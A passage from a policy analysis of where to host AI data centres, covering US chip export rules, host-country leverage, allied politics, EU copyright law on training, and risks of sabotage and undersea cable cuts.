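| US government | New chip deliveries and some new uses of installed chips | Within days, through a new rule |
| Nvidia | The next delivery | When the customer next needs chips |
| Owner or operator | Any job or customer on the machines | Within minutes |
| Host country | The electricity supply | Within minutes in an emergency |
| Host country | Expansion, or the whole business | Months or years, through permits, taxes and courts |

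The operator has the most direct control and can use it from another continent. A Norwegian minister might be able to get a site disconnected from the grid, but couldn't make it run a particular model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a Microsoft data centre in Kenya is still largely foreign infrastructure, and that an AI system running there would fall behind if its provider stopped updating it. Having the machines on its soil still makes it easier for the host to tax the owner, inspect the site and insist on local partners than if the company served the country from abroad.

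The host loses leverage as the chips age. Its leverage is greatest just after the owner has spent about $12 billion per gigawatt on buildings and power equipment that can't be moved. Four years later, when the chips need replacing, the owner can put the new ones in another country. The US government and Nvidia also have more leverage then, because a site that can't get new chips keeps running but becomes less and less competitive.

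Nvidia can hurt a customer by delaying its deliveries. *Nvidia's Grip on Nordic AI* (Teige, 2026) describes how much say the company retains over deliveries to a project in northern Norway, where a partner is preparing to install tens of thousands of Nvidia processors. In the Carnegie model, a three-month delay costs a 100 MW American site $178 million, so being moved down the delivery list could be expensive. The host government has no formal say in the order of deliveries.

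### What American export rules allow

The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, is the closest the United States has come to favouring allied hosts by law. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries as one of the rule's aims. Companies could send chips freely to 18 close partners, including Canada, Norway, Sweden, Finland, France and Australia. Most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, faced limits on how many they could import.

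The rule also limited where American companies could build. To get a general authorisation, a company had to keep at least half of its AI computing in the United States and no more than a quarter outside the United States and the 18 partners. A company that put half of its AI computing abroad would therefore have had to put at least half of that share in partner countries.

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, called the rule overly complex and bureaucratic. The president signed AI agreements in the Gulf that week.

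Allied hosts kept their easy access to chips. The 2023 rules, summarised in JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, require a licence to send advanced chips to a country on any of several lists of risky destinations, unless that country is also in a favoured group. The allies that analysts usually propose as hosts are in that group.

Since July 2026, the UAE government and approved companies have not needed US licences for AI chips, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). The approved companies include G42, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Eight months before the change, G42 needed permission to buy 35,000 chips. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites as a reason the country's support for American security interests, including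 in the war with Iran. Saudi Arabia does not have this exemption, so the Saudi company Humain still has to apply for licences.

Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the change, saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of a Trump family crypto company and pointing to reports that sensitive technology might reach China. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for debate within the administration. That seems a real loss, because each licence application gave officials a chance to refuse. They can still remove a company from the approved list, but someone now has to push for it.

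American hyperscalers can now send chips to Abu Dhabi about as easily as to Narvik. An ally's remaining advantage is that its own startups can buy chips without getting onto an approved list.

A newer rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers customers who rent chips. Until then, American export controls didn't stop a data centre abroad from renting computing to a Chinese company that couldn't have bought the same chips, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule requires a licence if a data centre anywhere will supply a "significant volume" of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

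Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. One of Nvidia's GB200 chips scores about 40,000, so the limit is roughly 300 chips drawing 0.6 MW. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's computing between sites. The rule also applies if a site takes on such a customer after its chips have arrived. Sites that already had such a customer have 90 days to get a licence.

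Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, are exempt. The exemption probably covers most of what TikTok does at its Norwegian data centre. But if TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, wanted to train a large language model there, the operator would probably need permission from the US government.

The November rule also shows how an ally could lose its access. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of chips being diverted from those countries. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting one other senior official, without a vote in Congress. BIS made the rule public only three days before it took effect. American companies in the five countries are exempt if the seller reports the sales. If the United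 States imposed the same requirements on an ally, they would hurt the ally's own AI companies first and might barely affect American hyperscalers there.

### What Pax Silica does for data centres

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and computing. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025, according to Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026). Of the main proposed hosts, only Australia signed then. The UAE joined a month later, and the European Commission signed for the EU in June 2026, as EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026) reports.

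So far the initiative has done little for a developer looking for a site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call it a good first step but suspect that the administration's plans for data centres focus on the Gulf. The administration has said it intends to create an investment consortium, which could eventually help to pay for sites. Membership doesn't guarantee access to chips, though. Singapore was one of the first signatories, but eleven months later it was on the list of countries that need licences.

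More usefully, the Carnegie paper proposes that allies fast-track approval of each other's infrastructure investments. This could help where a foreign investor has to wait for a security review. It wouldn't move anyone up the grid queue in Narvik, which is Statnett's responsibility.

### Are democratic hosts better?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries that host AI computing will influence how AI develops, because they can tax it, regulate it and decide who uses it. They want democracies to have that influence for two main reasons. Autocracies tend to hide failures, as the Soviet Union did at Chernobyl, which makes a catastrophic AI accident more likely. Advanced AI could also remove some traditional limits on an autocrat's power, since a ruler with automated workers and cheap surveillance depends less on people who might demand rights. Allies also have the advantage of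 sharing American defence commitments.

The argument about accidents is stronger when applied to developers than to hosts. Soviet engineers both designed and ran Chernobyl, but if OpenAI trains a model in Abu Dhabi, the people who decide how carefully to test it will mostly be in San Francisco. The same people would decide if OpenAI trained the model in Finland. The Carnegie paper itself says that a host doesn't automatically control the models that companies train there.

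The worry about repression is better founded, but it mainly concerns chips that the host's own companies control. The 100,000 chips a year that American and Emirati officials discussed for G42 in 2025 could support extensive surveillance, regardless of where Microsoft and OpenAI put their own chips. That risk is a good reason to limit what G42 can buy and a weaker reason to keep American companies from renting buildings in Abu Dhabi, although their rent and presence do strengthen the government.

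If hosts have a lot of influence, the United States has to worry about its allies' influence too. The Carnegie paper compares hosts to OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and suggests that even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing would be enough to cause real harm if the host could credibly take it offline. At the end of 2025, a share that size was less than 3 GW. Canada might find this influence attractive, but an American official might see it as a reason to build in the United States instead.

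Democracies also interfere with data centres quite often. Allied governments have rationed power and allowed local moratoriums, and Ontario took only three months to drop its plan to spare existing data centres from higher rates. Open debate gives opponents of a data centre a better chance of winning, which is good for residents but makes the site less predictable for its owner.

Still, these governments have mostly raised prices or refused new connections, and have done so publicly. A developer in Ontario can read the bill, lobby against it and go to court. In Quebec, a judge struck down the government's decrees on data-centre rates. A court in Abu Dhabi seems very unlikely to overrule the ruling family in this way. The best argument for a democratic host is therefore that it is less likely to act suddenly against a cluster already running. This claim is more modest than the Carnegie one,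 but the evidence for it is better.

Allied intelligence and police powers are a separate problem. Brookings warns that even close allies can have laws that compel a company to disclose data or change its operations, and that these don't always suit American interests. A 2018 Australian law, for example, lets the government order technology companies to build new ways for its agencies to get access, as long as these don't weaken security for everyone. Sweden's signals intelligence agency can tap cables that cross the country's border, with a court's permission. American companies already work under such laws, so the laws are manageable for ordinary cloud services, but a developer might be less willing to accept them for a model it hasn't announced.

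### Which work could go where

Brookings set out these problems in August 2026 as the start of a project that Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, is helping to fund. It asks:

- how likely and how serious the threats to foreign sites are;
- how host countries' laws, security and political alignment differ;
- how much safer a site is if an American hyperscaler operates it;
- when hosting would make the United States too dependent on another country;
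- which risks technology, contracts or diplomacy could reduce.

The answers are due in a series of papers over nine months, until about May 2027. The first paper doesn't say which countries should get which work, but it calls frontier development the most sensitive, including both training and the inference researchers use in experiments. Every foreign site gives spies another place to try to steal a model's weights.

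A developer's dependence on a host country can be judged by what would happen if the host shut a site down. If the developer answers customers' requests (inference) from ten equal sites that each run at 70% of capacity, and one closes, the other nine can take over its work by running at 78%. Threatening a shutdown would therefore gain the host very little. But if the developer is training its main model on a single 1 GW site, a shutdown stops the whole run until it can find another gigawatt. Inference is therefore safer than training to put in a country whose politics might change, except where customers' data has to stay in that country.

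Brookings also compares concentrated AI clusters to Taiwan's chip factories, which the United States depends on and might have to defend. It warns that clusters abroad could draw the country into new security commitments. This is a bigger concern in the Gulf than in Norway or Canada, which the United States has already promised to defend.

### Why allies worry about Washington

The hosts have their own reasons to fear depending on the United States. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including Norway, Sweden, Finland and France, in a dispute over Greenland, then dropped the threat within a week. During that week, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to work together in a speech in Davos. He said Canada was cooperating with other democracies on AI so that it wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers".

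Phillips-Robins and colleagues find such worries understandable but think American technology and money remain indispensable. They argue that a coalition without the United States would be too small to compete with China, or would push democracies into uncomfortable partnerships with states that don't share their principles. They cite the French-Emirati data-centre venture as an example of what happens when the United States doesn't lead.

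American leadership looked less reassuring in June. The Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A country with a data centre of Nvidia chips couldn't have prevented this, because the order applied to the models rather than the chips. But the machines would have kept running, and their users could have switched to another model, perhaps one of Mistral's.

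Hosting a cluster therefore protects a country from a shortage of computing much better than from losing access to a particular American model. To be safe from both, it would also need models that it can run without anyone's permission. Even then it wouldn't be independent, because a Canadian-owned site in Ontario needs Nvidia chips as much as a Microsoft-owned one does.

Foreign ownership also limits how "sovereign" a computing cluster can be. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American company controls, even if the server is in France. A French hospital that wants to avoid this needs a cloud provider outside American jurisdiction.

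Hosts could ask for more in return for scarce electricity. A province could require the cluster's owner to reserve a tenth of the computing for local users, or to keep serving hospitals during a trade dispute. An American company could honestly make the first promise, but it couldn't promise to defy an order from its own government to cut off service, so the second would be much less reliable unless the US government signed it too.

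### Training under European law

The EU's AI Act gives developers little reason to train outside Europe. Its main duties for general-purpose models apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, even if it trained the model in Texas. The developer has to document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. For the most powerful models, it also has to assess and reduce serious risks.

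Copyright depends more on location, because training involves copying many works. A 2019 EU directive allows companies to copy works for data mining unless the owners have reserved their rights. American developers instead rely on fair use, a defence that courts apply case by case. A training run might therefore be lawful in Texas but infringe copyright in Finland if its data includes books whose publishers have opted out. The AI Act asks developers to respect these opt-outs wherever they train, but a publisher could more easily sue over copies made in Europe.

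Where a model is trained can affect copyright claims against its developer. In a British case in 2025, Getty Images dropped its main claim that Stability AI had infringed its copyright by training on its pictures, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. A developer that moved a training run to an allied country could give copyright owners there the evidence that Getty lacked.

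Copyright law may make training harder in Australia than in the EU. In October 2025 the Australian government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training, so a developer there might have to license much more of its data. For a frontier training run, copyright may matter as much as the price of gas. Inference carries less of this risk, because answering requests doesn't involve copying the training data again.

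### Sabotage and cable cuts

A missile attack on a data centre in Norway, Finland or Canada would be an attack on NATO, so it is much less likely there than in the Gulf, where Iran has already hit three sites. The more likely danger is sabotage of power lines or outdoor equipment, such as transformers, by a government that can deny involvement.

Europe has had several such attacks on its power systems. In May 2025 saboteurs set fire to a substation and damaged a pylon near Cannes, cutting power to about 160,000 French homes. A month earlier, hackers opened a valve at a Norwegian dam and let water run for four hours. Norway's security service later said they were pro-Russian. Neither attack did lasting damage. Most sites could afford a few days without power. A 100 MW data centre would lose about $33 million in five days at the Carnegie model's opening rent.

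Losing a large transformer would be much worse, because the wait for a new one can reach five years in North America, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A spare usually costs several million dollars, about what a new 100 MW site earns in a day, so an owner should keep one nearby.

Narvik shares a risk with the Abu Dhabi campus because both are close to military bases. Norway keeps fighter jets on alert at Evenes, a short drive away, and has a naval base at Ramsund. In a war with Russia, the whole area would be a likely target, though it would be better defended than most of northern Norway.

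Undersea cables are easier to attack. In November 2024, two data cables in the Baltic Sea were cut, one between Finland and Germany. On Christmas Day, a power cable and four data cables connected to Finland were damaged, and Finnish investigators suspected a tanker of dragging its anchor across them. The power cable was out of service for about six months. Losing a power cable can raise electricity prices, but it doesn't disconnect a data centre from the national grid.

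If a cable is cut, operators can usually send data by another route. Finland and Norway have land routes through Sweden, but Iceland depends entirely on undersea cables, so it would be a riskier place for inference. A training run inside one campus could continue even if every cable were cut, because its chips mostly exchange data with each other. The developer would mainly need a connection to save copies elsewhere. Over a single 100-gigabit link, the weights of the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's example would take a little over three hours to send, and everything needed to resume training might take a day. A run split between Finland and Germany would be more vulnerable, because losing the connection would force each site to stop or continue alone with fewer chips.
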